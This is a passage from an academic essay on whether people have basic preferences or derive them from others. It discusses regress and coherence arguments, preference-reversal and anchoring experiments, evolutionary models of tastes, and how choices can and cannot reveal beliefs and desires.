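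A defender of intrinsic preferences could also describe their objects more fully. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives "intrinsic" utility to outcomes that settle everything the agent cares about. If the description of a healthy life already specifies what the neighbours feel and who has suffered, news about the neighbours can't change how much the agent wants that life. But a preference between two such lives is not an abstract preference for health. Bradley also doubts that people can usually describe consequences so fully. For example, how much someone values extra income may depend on whether she is ill, because illness can give her more to spend money on or make the money harder to enjoy. To give the income a fixed value, she would have to specify how much her family would help her, which services the state would provide, and how she would feel.

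### The regress argument

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that at least one of a person's preferences must be basic, meaning that it rests on no other preference. If every preference rested on another, the chain of reasons behind her preference for soup, for example, would either never end or return to a preference already in the chain. An endless chain would require her to store infinitely many preferences in a finite brain. A circular one would make a preference part of its own ground or justification, which they think is impossible or at least very odd.

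The premise about storage is doubtful, because a single stored rule can produce infinitely many preferences. Someone who prefers more money to less prefers $2 to $1, $3 to $2, and so on without limit. But these preferences all rest on the same general one, so they don't form an endless chain of deeper preferences. Such a chain would need a new reason at every step, and Hume's imagined man ran out of reasons after two. An endless chain is very unlikely, though the brain's limited size alone doesn't rule it out.

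Coherentists, who think that attitudes can justify one another by fitting together, reject the premise that rules out circles. Strohmaier and Messerli give an example of a circle that does look bad, in which someone prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money, and prefers thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance. But they concede that circles are more plausible if "rests on" means only that she would not have one preference without the other. Two playing cards, for example, can lean together so that either would fall without the other. Strohmaier and Messerli rule out circles of grounding because the grounding preference is supposed to be more fundamental than the one it grounds. A coherentist may reply that this assumes the ordering in dispute.

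The philosopher Gilbert Harman questioned the demand for a chain of reasons in *Change in View* (1986), writing mainly about beliefs. People rarely keep track of why they formed a belief, so it makes little sense to require grounds for every one. On the coherence theory that Harman favoured, a person may keep a belief until she has some special reason to doubt it, and then she should make the change that leaves her beliefs fitting together best. A coherentist about preferences can likewise say that the diner doesn't have to justify wanting health, or wanting soup, until that desire conflicts with something else she wants, and that she may then give up either one.

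This answer gives every preference some standing of its own, and it has to. Suppose a woman wants to swim partly because it keeps her fit, and wants to be fit partly because it helps her swim. Each desire has 1 unit of strength of its own and gains half the strength of the other:

swim = 1 + ½ × fit

fit = 1 + ½ × swim

Both desires then have a strength of 2, so mutual support has doubled them. If neither had any strength of its own, both would be 0. If neither had any strength of its own but each took on the full strength of the other, the equations would require only that the two strengths be equal. Both could be 0, 5 or 100, so the equations would not determine how much she wants to swim.

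So desires can strengthen each other, but at least one of them must have some strength that doesn't come from any other desire, and to that extent it is basic. The regress argument succeeds in this modest form, but it doesn't show that the basic preferences are few, abstract or unchanging.

### Finding something to live for

The philosopher David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends*, describes a circle of ends that forms over time. As a teenager, Kate has no idea what to do with her life, but she wants a career. She chooses surgery in order to have one, then comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her wish for a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end. Her wish to settle on a career disappears once she has chosen one, but she still wants to be a surgeon. If she had wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose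 her reason once she stopped caring about prestige.

Schmidtz suggests that choosing a career or a spouse serves the wider end of finding something to live for. Having something to live for strengthens Kate's will to survive, and surviving lets her carry on with the work she has chosen. Her chosen ends therefore help her survive, and her survival serves those ends. Schmidtz thinks this circle is not vicious, because each link is an empirical claim. The circle starts with the instinct to survive, but he compares that instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundations of a building.

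He contrasts Kate with someone who would be healthier if she ate broccoli just for the taste rather than for her health. That person has a reason to cultivate a taste for broccoli only as long as she wants to be healthy, so health remains at the end of her chain.

Schmidtz offers this only as a possibility. Even where it holds, people still have basic preferences. Kate's desire to be a surgeon now rests on no other desire, whatever purpose it served when she acquired it. The example counts against a fixed set of basic preferences because at forty she has a basic desire that she didn't have at fifteen, and it is for something fairly concrete. Schmidtz also mentions a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important partly because his devotion to it has withered his capacity to care about anything else. His desire for chess is basic, but he might have had a different basic desire if he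 had spent his youth differently.

### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Both the network and Schmidtz's circle assume that a person has preferences before anyone asks about them. Experiments on gambling cast doubt on that. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of bets such as this one:

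| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Bigger prize | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each of 12 pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each if they owned it. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But in six pairs that had no bets in common, 127 of the students (73 per cent) asked more for the bigger-prize bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The other six pairs gave almost the same results. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it. The students weren't indifferent between the bets, since those who chose the safer one rated the strength of their preference at about 3.1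 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), whether or not their prices later contradicted it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 14 students individually, with a roulette wheel and real winnings, to see whether carelessness caused the reversals. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final one. The students still chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other in 32 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent for the opposite pattern. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same kind of reversal among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

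Their explanation is that people handle the two tasks differently. Someone who has to name a price starts with the prize and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but a choice between two bets has no natural starting point. In another experiment, with 49 pairs, the size of the prizes affected only the students' prices, and differences in the possible losses affected only their choices. Students chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the other bet had the larger loss, and 34 per cent of the time when the safer bet did.

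If two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings, neither ranking is obviously the person's real preference. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist in such cases. Whichever way they were asked, the students presumably wanted to win more money rather than less, and to have a better chance of winning it, but the weight they gave to the prize and to the risk varied with the task. Dietrich and List could say that a different property became salient each time while the weighing relation stayed the same.

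### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay. They presented 55 business students with six products whose average retail price was about $70. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to an actual purchase, so they had a reason to take the questions seriously. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers to the fifth with the highest.

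| Product | Average price, lowest numbers | Average price, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the other. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary levels and sensible differences "coherent arbitrariness".

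The students may have been unsure how much they would enjoy the products, so in a second experiment 132 participants listened to an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds before they put a price on hearing it again. Some first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of noise, three times each. On average, the 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them did not close over the nine rounds.

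The first price a person stated affected the later ones. In an experiment with longer noises, one group priced 100 seconds first and 600 seconds last, and the other group did the reverse. The average price of 600 seconds was $5.16 when it came first and $7.15 when it came last. For 100 seconds, the average was $3.78 when first and $2.01 when last. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people's first answer in an unfamiliar situation is largely arbitrary, and that people keep their later answers consistent with it.

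In an auction, students in groups of six to eight bid against one another for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. The bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had first considered $1 still asked for more than groups that had first considered 10 cents. The $1 groups earned an average of 59 cents per sound, while the 10-cent groups earned 8 cents.

These results weaken the inference from consistent choices to stable tastes, which revealed preference theory encourages. Someone who remembers her earlier choices and keeps to them will satisfy the theory's axioms, so a theorist can construct a utility function for her even if her first choice was arbitrary. Ariely and colleagues point out that Becker had noticed something similar in 1962. Shoppers who picked at random from the baskets they could afford would still buy less of a good, on average, when its price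 rose. Economists therefore can't infer stable tastes from sensible responses to prices.

The size of the effect is less certain. When the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, they found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Arbitrary numbers evidently don't affect every valuation as much as they affected the price of the keyboard. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

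### A few basic values, or none

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked in the title of a 1991 article on measuring people's values, "Is There Anything in There?" He contrasted two answers. One is that people have a ready value for almost any question a researcher might ask. The other is that they have settled values only on familiar matters, where they have had time to think and learn from experience, and must work out everything else from a few basic values. The diner knows at once whether she prefers coffee to tea, but she probably has no ready answer when asked what she would pay to reduce her risk of a heart attack by one in a thousand.

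When people respond inconsistently, a researcher who assumes they have ready-made values will suspect a badly worded question, while one who assumes they have only basic values will expect responses to unfamiliar questions to shift as people work them out. Fischhoff's second answer is compatible with the derivation view, since it says people do derive their particular preferences, though only when they need them and sometimes badly.

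The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) and denies that people have stable hidden desires from which other preferences could be derived. He begins with Anna Karenina. There is no fact about whether she really wanted to die beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks that if a real Anna had survived and someone had asked her why she jumped, she would have made up an interpretation of her own behaviour, much as a reader does. He draws partly on experiments in which people explain choices they never made. In his view, people seem consistent because they remember what they did before and use it as a precedent.

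### What people construct preferences from

One reply is that people construct preferences out of something, which may include stable desires. When students in the experiment with the longer noises ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk was spoiled, the anchor did not affect its rank. In another experiment, students chose between 30 seconds of noise and 30 seconds with a finger in a tightened vise. Among those who had started with a low anchor, 72 per cent chose the noise, compared with 64 per cent of those who had started with a high one. Chance could easily explain this difference, though with only 44 students, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results suggest that the anchor changed how people converted their dislike of the noise into dollars, not how much they disliked it. To set the right price, they would have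 had to compare the noise with everything the money could buy.

Ariely and colleagues also ran an experiment without money that makes this reply harder to defend. They offered 59 people a choice between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Some first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to a medium-sized drink, while others considered three minutes. The first group would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the second group 162 seconds. Both groups accepted more noise to avoid a larger drink. So the participants had a stable dislike of both noise and vinegar, but apparently no fixed rate for trading one for the other.

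That rate matters for the derivation view. The diner may always want to be healthy and to enjoy her food. These two desires determine her choice if the soup is both healthier and tastier. If the soup is healthier but the burger is tastier, her choice also depends on how much health is worth to her in terms of taste, which the weights in an additive utility function represent. If those weights depend on which question she happened to consider first, she has basic preferences, but they don't determine what she orders in this case.

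An experiment could help to decide whether people construct their choices from stable desires or only from precedents. Researchers would offer people unfamiliar dishes and estimate the rate at which each person gives up taste for health. They would then use an arbitrary first question to push a random half of the people towards healthy choices and the other half towards tasty ones. Months later, when the participants had forgotten the episode, the researchers would estimate the rates again with new dishes. If people have stable desires, each person should return to roughly her original rate. If only precedents matter, the two halves' rates should differ for as long as the participants remember their choices, and afterwards each person's rate should depend on whatever other precedent comes to mind.

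Years of ordinary lunches are precedents too, so the researchers would also need to include choices unlike any she had made before, such as choices between medical treatments that differ in their benefits and unpleasantness. If her rate for food predicted those choices, a general concern for health would explain this better than her memory of lunches. In the study by Ariely and colleagues, the participants' prices did not converge over nine rounds of noise, but the sessions lasted about 25 minutes, and the participants could easily remember their first answers.

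## The view that desires for means become basic

Kate, the teenager in Schmidtz's example, chose surgery because she wanted a career, and later wanted to be a surgeon for its own sake. John Stuart Mill thought many people come to want money in the same way. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it for what it buys, but some come to associate it so closely with those things that they want it for itself, like a miser who saves money he will never spend.

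Mill also believed that people ultimately want only happiness, so he described money as part of the miser's happiness, no longer a means to it. The miser's desire for money derives from a desire for enjoyment if he hoards because he enjoys knowing that he is rich, but it is basic if he would go on hoarding without enjoying it.

### Allport's functional autonomy

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that such changes are a normal part of growing up. Allport, an American personality psychologist, was writing against colleagues who traced all adult motives to a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for example, attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, an old man's philanthropy and a mother's care for her children to the same parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but he thought any remaining bond was "historical, not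 functional", meaning that the earlier motives no longer sustain the adult ones.

One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker. He no longer needs the sea, yet he craves it more than ever. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. Both men have lost their original reason, but they may have found a new one. If the banker longs for the sea because he wants to get away from his desk, his desire is still derived, but from a different desire.

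Allport also cites experiments in which rats that had learnt a habit while hungry often kept it up after they had eaten their fill. In another experiment he cites, the psychologist W. C. Olson twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, their ears had healed, but the rats still made a great many cleaning movements. Allport also mentions industrial workers who sped up for a special incentive and kept up the pace after it ended.

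In all these cases the behaviour outlasted its original purpose, but a habit can continue without any desire behind it. The rats may not have wanted clean ears. The banker shows more than a habit if he looks for new ways to get to sea, such as buying a boat.

McDougall had asked why, if means can turn into ends, people's best-practised skills don't motivate them most. Adults have dressed themselves thousands of times and rarely do it for its own sake. Allport replied that only unfinished skills and projects motivate people. A learner is eager to drive and loses the eagerness once driving is automatic, whereas a scholar never runs out of problems. This is a good answer about skills, but Allport also counts phobias as autonomous, and a phobia is not an unfinished skill or project. His answer also doesn't explain why many people spend decades in demanding jobs without coming to love them.

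### Why people want food and not only descendants

A similar change may have happened over many generations. Natural selection favours whatever leads animals to leave more descendants, and food is only a means to that. Yet people want food for its own sake. As Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, people also readily give up having more children to consume more of other things. An animal that wanted only descendants, and worked out what to eat from that, might seem likely to do better.

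Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers someone who chooses repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds, such as the two arms of a slot machine. Each arm yields various amounts of food, and each amount brings offspring at a certain rate. If the person's utility for food matches that rate, she can have as many offspring as possible on average over a long series of choices by following a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves a converse: anyone whose rule works this well whatever the odds must choose as if she had that utility function.

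She could instead try each arm, count her children and stay with the arm that brought more. But nobody has enough children for this to work reliably. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A brings two children with probability 2/3 and one child with probability 1/3, and option B has the reverse odds. Someone who tries each option once and then commits to the better one, choosing at random if they tie, ends up with A only two thirds of the time. Her average number of children is then

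2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9

or about 1.56. Someone born with a preference for A always chooses it and has 5/3 on average, or about 1.67. If the two types start out equally common and reproduce at these rates, the second is about four times as common after twenty generations.

Robson and Robalino compare natural selection to the owner of a firm, who sets a manager's incentives but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows more about them. Over many generations, selection can produce a taste for a balanced diet, whose benefits no individual could discover from her own few children, but it can't adapt tastes to which valley has berries this year. People therefore inherit tastes for foods and work out for themselves where to look. The taste for berries is basic, and a preference for one valley over another derives from that taste and beliefs about the valleys.

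The philosopher Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors ever faced problems like the two-armed bandit. This is a fair criticism of the model as history, but it weakens the argument about learning from one's own children less, because people have few children whatever problems they face.

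### When beliefs are unreliable

How strong should an inherited taste be? Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer with a model of a single decision. A person can eat something or leave it. If she eats, she survives long enough to reproduce with probability p, and if she doesn't, with probability q. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to another, and she has only imperfect evidence about them, from which she forms the estimates p′ and q′. Her utility is 1 if she survives to reproduce and 0 if she doesn't, plus an amount y for the act of eating, whatever happens afterwards. If δ = p′ − q′ is the advantage she sees in eating, she eats when

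y + δ > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels's argument depends on the assumption that a person turns all her evidence into estimates by the same rule, even though some is more trustworthy. A perfect reasoner would give less weight to the poorer evidence, but she would have to know which evidence was poor. Samuelson and Swinkels doubt that people could inherit such knowledge. A mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, and selection will preserve the change if it helps. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error to evolve.

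Let Δ = p − q be the true advantage of eating. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the average of Δ never falls as δ rises, and prove that the best value of y satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

E is the average of Δ over the occasions when she is undecided, which are those when δ = −y. With the best y, eating and not eating are equally good on average on those occasions. If the two are equally good on average when she judges them equal (δ = 0), the best y is zero, and she does best by wanting only to survive and reproduce. Otherwise, a taste or distaste for the food itself improves her chances.

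In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and she knows its value exactly. If she doesn't eat, her chance is always one third, but her estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. She therefore tends to underestimate the danger of going hungry, and the best y is one third.

| What she knows and wants | Chance of surviving to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Poor information, no taste for food (y = 0) | 50.0% |
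| Poor information, the best taste (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Poor information, a taste so strong that she always eats (y = 1) | 50.0% |
| Perfect information, no taste for food | 55.6% |

The best taste makes up for a little under half of what her poor information costs her.

So the strength of a taste need not reflect how valuable the food is. If people can see what an activity leads to, they need no separate desire for it. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest, for example, that someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. The model therefore predicts that the means that become basic are those whose benefits people misjudge when the decision is close.

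Rayo and Robson reach a similar conclusion with a model in which the person reasons correctly from her own evidence but lacks the information that selection has built into her tastes. Suppose ancestral experience points to eating 10 units of some food, her own evidence points to 6, and the ancestral information is three times as precise. The best choice is a weighted average, ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 6 = 9. She will choose 9 if her utility function includes a penalty for deviating from 10, even though she believes that 6 would be better for her reproductive success.

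### A taste for sugar

Sweet foods gave human ancestors energy, and they could benefit without knowing why. A taste for sugar helped them survive, but it is basic to the person who has it, because y counts towards her utility whatever she believes about the consequences. With a y of one third, she eats even when she thinks that eating lowers her chance of survival by 30 percentage points. Similarly, a person today may know that sugar damages her teeth and still want cake. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* give the taste for sweet and fatty foods as an example of "mismatch" between the conditions in which people evolved and those in which they now live.

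Her choice of cake on a given day can still be partly derived, because δ changes with her beliefs. If she becomes convinced that the cake is dangerous enough, she won't choose it.

A basic taste for sweetness fits the views of Pettit and of Dietrich and List, because sweetness is a property that many foods share. But having descendants is a more general end than eating sweet things, and a person may not want descendants at all. Anyone who tried to find her basic preferences by following the chain of purposes to its most general end would therefore miss her taste for sweetness and might attribute to her a desire she doesn't have.

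Some fears resist information in the same way. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp full of snakes whose bite is always fatal. Anyone who crosses it has a one in 1,000 chance of being bitten. They also imagine a poisonous mushroom that kills two in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but almost everyone who tries the mushroom learns to stop. Someone who crosses the swamp every day gets no warning before the bite, and has about an even chance of being dead after 700 crossings. An inborn fear is therefore more useful against snakes than against mushrooms, and it protects people only if it persists when they think the swamp is safe.

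The model also allows for desires that depend on what is available. A hunter may be fairly good at judging the dangers of a hunt but bad at judging whether she can safely skip a meal. In one numerical version, the best push towards accepting is 1/8 when she would have to hunt for the steak and 3/8 when it is in front of her. If eating steak adds 1/8 to her utility in both cases, she needs a utility of −1/4 for leaving a steak that she can see and smell. A dieter with such a utility function may be content with salad at home but unhappy with the same salad in a steakhouse, and she may pay to avoid the steakhouse even if she is certain to resist the steak. Her utility from a salad therefore depends on what else was on offer, which a fixed ranking of meals by healthiness and taste would leave out.

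### Storing the worth of a means

People may also come to value means directly because it takes too long to work out their worth afresh each time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes with artificial agents in mind, explains how this works in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). He calls basic values terminal and derived ones instrumental. In his example, someone's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or not:

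- U(sister lives) = 1 and U(sister dies) = 0
- P(sister lives | penicillin) = 0.9
- P(sister lives | no penicillin) = 0.3

Penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 and doing nothing 0.3. Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and Yudkowsky compares them to data types that cannot be converted into one another in a programming language. As with the diner's burger, penicillin's expected utility would fall if the brother's beliefs changed, for example to include that it causes pneumonia.

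In this simple scheme nothing has instrumental value, because every action leads straight to an outcome. But the calculation soon becomes too long. Someone who can choose among ten acts at each of six steps has a million plans to compare. If every sensible plan puts her in her car after the third step, she can compare 1,000 ways of getting into the car and then 1,000 ways of going on from there. She can then assign a value to being in the car and reuse it tomorrow without recalculating it.

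Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, makes a similar comparison with the chess program Deep Blue, which could look only a few moves ahead and so scored positions partly by the pieces left on the board. Robson suggests that such scores might come from analyzing many complete games to find how much each piece adds to the chance of winning. He also notes that utilities take less storage than a list of choices. Listing the choice for every pair of 100 foods would take 4,950 entries, whereas 100 utilities are enough if the person can compare two numbers.

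Yudkowsky regards an instrumental value as a shortcut to be dropped when it fails. For example, a driver who wants to get into her car doesn't rip off the door with a steam shovel. He also thinks an agent who wanted only descendants could avoid starving without wanting food for its own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels's result supports him where the agent's beliefs are accurate, since the best y is then zero. But people with poor information can benefit from a taste that does not depend on their beliefs.

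A stored value is not necessarily basic. Suppose the diner once worked out that soup is good for her, and now thinks of it as the better choice. If she hears that it does nothing for her health, she may go on ordering it for a while, then remember why she began and stop. But Yudkowsky doubts that people store the whole history of how they came to value things. If she has forgotten her reason, she may go on preferring soup despite the news, much as if she simply liked it.

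### Desires that came first

Some people who write about artificial agents doubt that terminal and instrumental values really differ, and they compare values with genes. The genes for chlorophyll are so important to plants that they seldom change, and many other genes help plants pass them on. The chlorophyll genes came early, the others evolved to work with them, and changing them would now disrupt the rest. The other genes can therefore wrongly appear to exist for the sake of the chlorophyll genes. A person's supposedly terminal values may likewise be only the ones she acquired first and built the others around.

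Suppose a woman has loved music since she was ten, and by forty her work and most of her friendships depend on it. She would find music very hard to give up, but that doesn't make her love of it basic, because she may now play mainly to keep the work and the friends.

The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a person's oldest or most firmly held desires are her basic ones. But the distinction between basic and derived desires still holds, because one desire can depend on another. If the woman would go on playing after losing the work and the friends, her love of music doesn't depend on them. People also like some things the first time they try them, before anything else in their lives depends on those things.

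### What sustains a desire now

Church's warning about childhood goals applies here too, because the origin of a desire does not settle what sustains it today. Sugar may have helped people's ancestors survive, but a guest may want a slice of cake only to please the host who baked it. Defenders of the acquired-basics view can accept this, because observers can test what a desire depends on now. Suppose the diner prefers soup for only one of the reasons in this table, and then learns that soup does nothing for her health.

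| Why she prefers soup | At first | After thinking it over |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to be healthy and believes that soup helps | She stops preferring it | She still doesn't prefer it |
| She has stored a value for soup and can recall why | She goes on preferring it | She stops |
| She likes soup for its own sake | She goes on preferring it | She goes on preferring it |

In a related test, psychologists train animals to work for a food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the animals still work for it. The timing of such tests matters. Allport mentions a mollusc that burrows in the sand in time with the tides and keeps up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. Someone who watched it for only two days might conclude that the rhythm no longer depended on the tide.

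A test also has to remove whatever supports the desire now, which may differ from what first produced it. The miser may have learnt thrift when he was poor and go on saving because he fears being poor again. In that case, he would save less if a rich relative credibly promised to support him for life. If he saved as much as before, he might want wealth for its own sake, or he might be attached to the banknotes themselves. If the government then issued new notes and announced that the old ones would soon be worthless, a miser who wanted wealth would exchange his old notes, while one who was attached to them would keep them.

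## Whether choices can reveal the desires behind them

If a desire for health is more than a pattern in what a diner orders, an observer needs a way to find out whether she has it. Economists and philosophers usually start from her choices. But many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same choice, and an observer can infer very little about her next lunch from one lunch.

### Too specific to predict anything

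Till Grüne (now Grüne-Yanoff) describes a dilemma for anyone who explains behaviour by preferences in *Rational Causes*, his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. If we see a man in Wellington boots, we can conclude at most that he prefers them to sneakers in wet weather, in the countryside, when he is about to cross a meadow, not that he prefers them in general. But that exact situation will not recur, so a preference this specific predicts nothing new.

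To predict new choices, we need to know a person's more general preferences. In another of Grüne's examples, a mugger stops a woman who has never been mugged before, and she calmly hands over her wallet. We could have predicted this if we had known that she puts her safety above her possessions, which we might have guessed from the large sums she spends on health insurance. But buying insurance is also a particular choice in a particular situation, and no single choice shows that she has the general preference.

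The dilemma concerns evidence. Grüne takes no position on whether people reason from general desires to particular choices, as Pettit thinks. Even if they do, an observer has to infer the desires from the choices.

### Diogenes and the price of wealth

Grüne's solution uses the agent's beliefs about causes. His example is the story in which Alexander the Great offers the philosopher Diogenes anything he wants, and Diogenes asks him to stand out of his light. Did Diogenes prefer poverty to wealth? Like Hansson, Grüne defines a general preference by comparing complete alternatives, so he has to decide which alternatives to compare.

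One could compare every life in which Diogenes is rich with every life in which he is poor. If lives differ in four yes-or-no properties, including wealth, that takes 64 comparisons, and one exception rules out a preference for either wealth or poverty. By this standard, a woman who loves Marmite doesn't prefer eating it to not eating it, because she would rather not eat it if she were allergic to it.

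Comparing lives that differ only in wealth takes just eight comparisons. But Grüne thinks this misses Diogenes' reason for refusing. As Grüne imagines him, Diogenes believes he could become rich only by accepting a patron's gift. He would then lose his independence and, with it, his credibility, and people would envy his wealth. So he compares these two lives:

| | Diogenes as he is | Diogenes if he were rich |
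|---|---|---|
| Has a patron | No | Yes |
| Is independent | Yes | No |
| Is credible | Yes | No |
| Is envied | No | Yes |

Grüne represents such beliefs as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To compare wealth with poverty, he considers only lives that could come about according to the diagram, and selects those that differ least from the agent's actual circumstances. A secret inheritance would also make Diogenes rich, without conditions, but he has no wealthy relative to leave him one. Since Diogenes turned down the life in the right-hand column, Grüne concludes that he prefers poverty to wealth.

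Actions need a further rule. Suppose Diogenes refuses the gift out of contempt for authority, and years earlier this contempt frustrated his father so much that his father became a tyrant to the family. Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be, so under it the refusal would be bad news about his family. But accepting the gift now would not help them. Grüne therefore deletes the arrows that lead into an action before comparing its results with those of the alternatives.

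With this method, an observer can predict that Diogenes would also refuse a rich merchant's gift. However, his preference for poverty is general but not basic. Grüne's Diogenes sees the attraction of money, which would let him stop begging and buy his freedom from his owner. If a wealthy uncle turned up, his preference might reverse, although he would value independence as much as before. General preferences constructed this way may not form a consistent ranking, because the lives compared when ranking wealth against fame can differ from those compared when ranking wealth against leisure.

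The method also requires a diagram of Diogenes' causal beliefs, and his refusal doesn't supply one. If he had hated luxury and thought the gift came without conditions, he would have given Alexander the same answer.

### Two diners who order the same soup

The lunch example shows how beliefs and desires can trade off. The burger habit gives a diner 0.6 more units of enjoyment than the soup habit, and she believes with probability p that it will cost her two years of life. Let w be the value she puts on a year of life, in units of enjoyment. She orders the soup when

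2pw > 0.6

Suppose Ada and Beth both order the soup. Ada thinks the probability that burgers are harmful is 0.5, and she values a year of life at 0.7. Beth is almost sure they are harmful but values a year at only 0.4. Then a large study convinces them both that the probability is 0.5.

| | p | w | 2pw | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, before the study | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 | Soup |
| Beth, before the study | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 | Soup |
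| Ada, after the study | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 | Soup |
| Beth, after the study | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Burger |

An observer who had watched them eat soup for years might have thought they cared equally about their health, and so would not have expected Beth to switch.

More lunches of the same kind would not have helped the observer. If the cook had improved the burger little by little before the study, Ada would have switched to it once it gave her 0.70 more units of enjoyment than the soup, and Beth once it gave her 0.72 more. These switching points would have revealed the product of p and w, but not p or w separately. Beth's fear of burgers looks like a concern for health, much as Pollak and Wachter found that differences in taste can look like differences in price.

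A different kind of choice can distinguish them. Suppose a doctor they both trust says that giving up dessert is certain to add one year to their lives, and dessert is worth 0.5 units of enjoyment to each of them. Ada gives it up and Beth doesn't. The choice distinguishes them only if they believe the doctor equally and value a year gained by skipping dessert as much as a year gained by avoiding burgers.

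The observer could also try to measure p directly, with a bet. Buchak traces this idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 wanted to measure people's beliefs without knowing in advance what they valued. If someone doesn't mind whether she wins a prize on heads or on tails, she must think the two equally likely, however much she wants the prize. Similarly, before the study comes out, the observer could offer each diner a choice between $100 if the study finds that burgers shorten lives and a 70 per cent chance of $100. Beth would bet on the study, and Ada would take the 70 per cent chance.

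### When money is worth more in one state

Ramsey's method requires the prize to be worth the same to the diner whichever way the bet turns out. But if burgers have already shortened her life, she may have less use for $100. Economists call a utility function state-dependent if the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains the problem with a version of an example from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, has paralysed a man, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. His wife can buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She is indifferent between buying it and not buying it. If he stays paralysed, the insurance gains her $90,000, and if he recovers, it costs her $10,000. Let m be what a dollar is worth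 to her if he recovers, compared with what it is worth if he doesn't. Her indifference then means that

P(paralysed) × 90,000 = P(recovers) × 10,000 × m

| Value of m | Her probability that he recovers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |

She loves her husband and would enjoy spending the money with him, so m is probably more than 1. Her attitude to the insurance fits every row equally well.

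The problem is general. Suppose someone maximises expected utility with probabilities p(s) and a utility function u that may vary with the state s. A theorist can choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as they leave every state possible, and multiply her utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). Since

q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x, s) = p(s) × u(x, s)

every option keeps the same expected utility. Even an observer who knew all her preferences between options could not tell which probabilities were hers. As Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, puts it, only the products matter to decisions.

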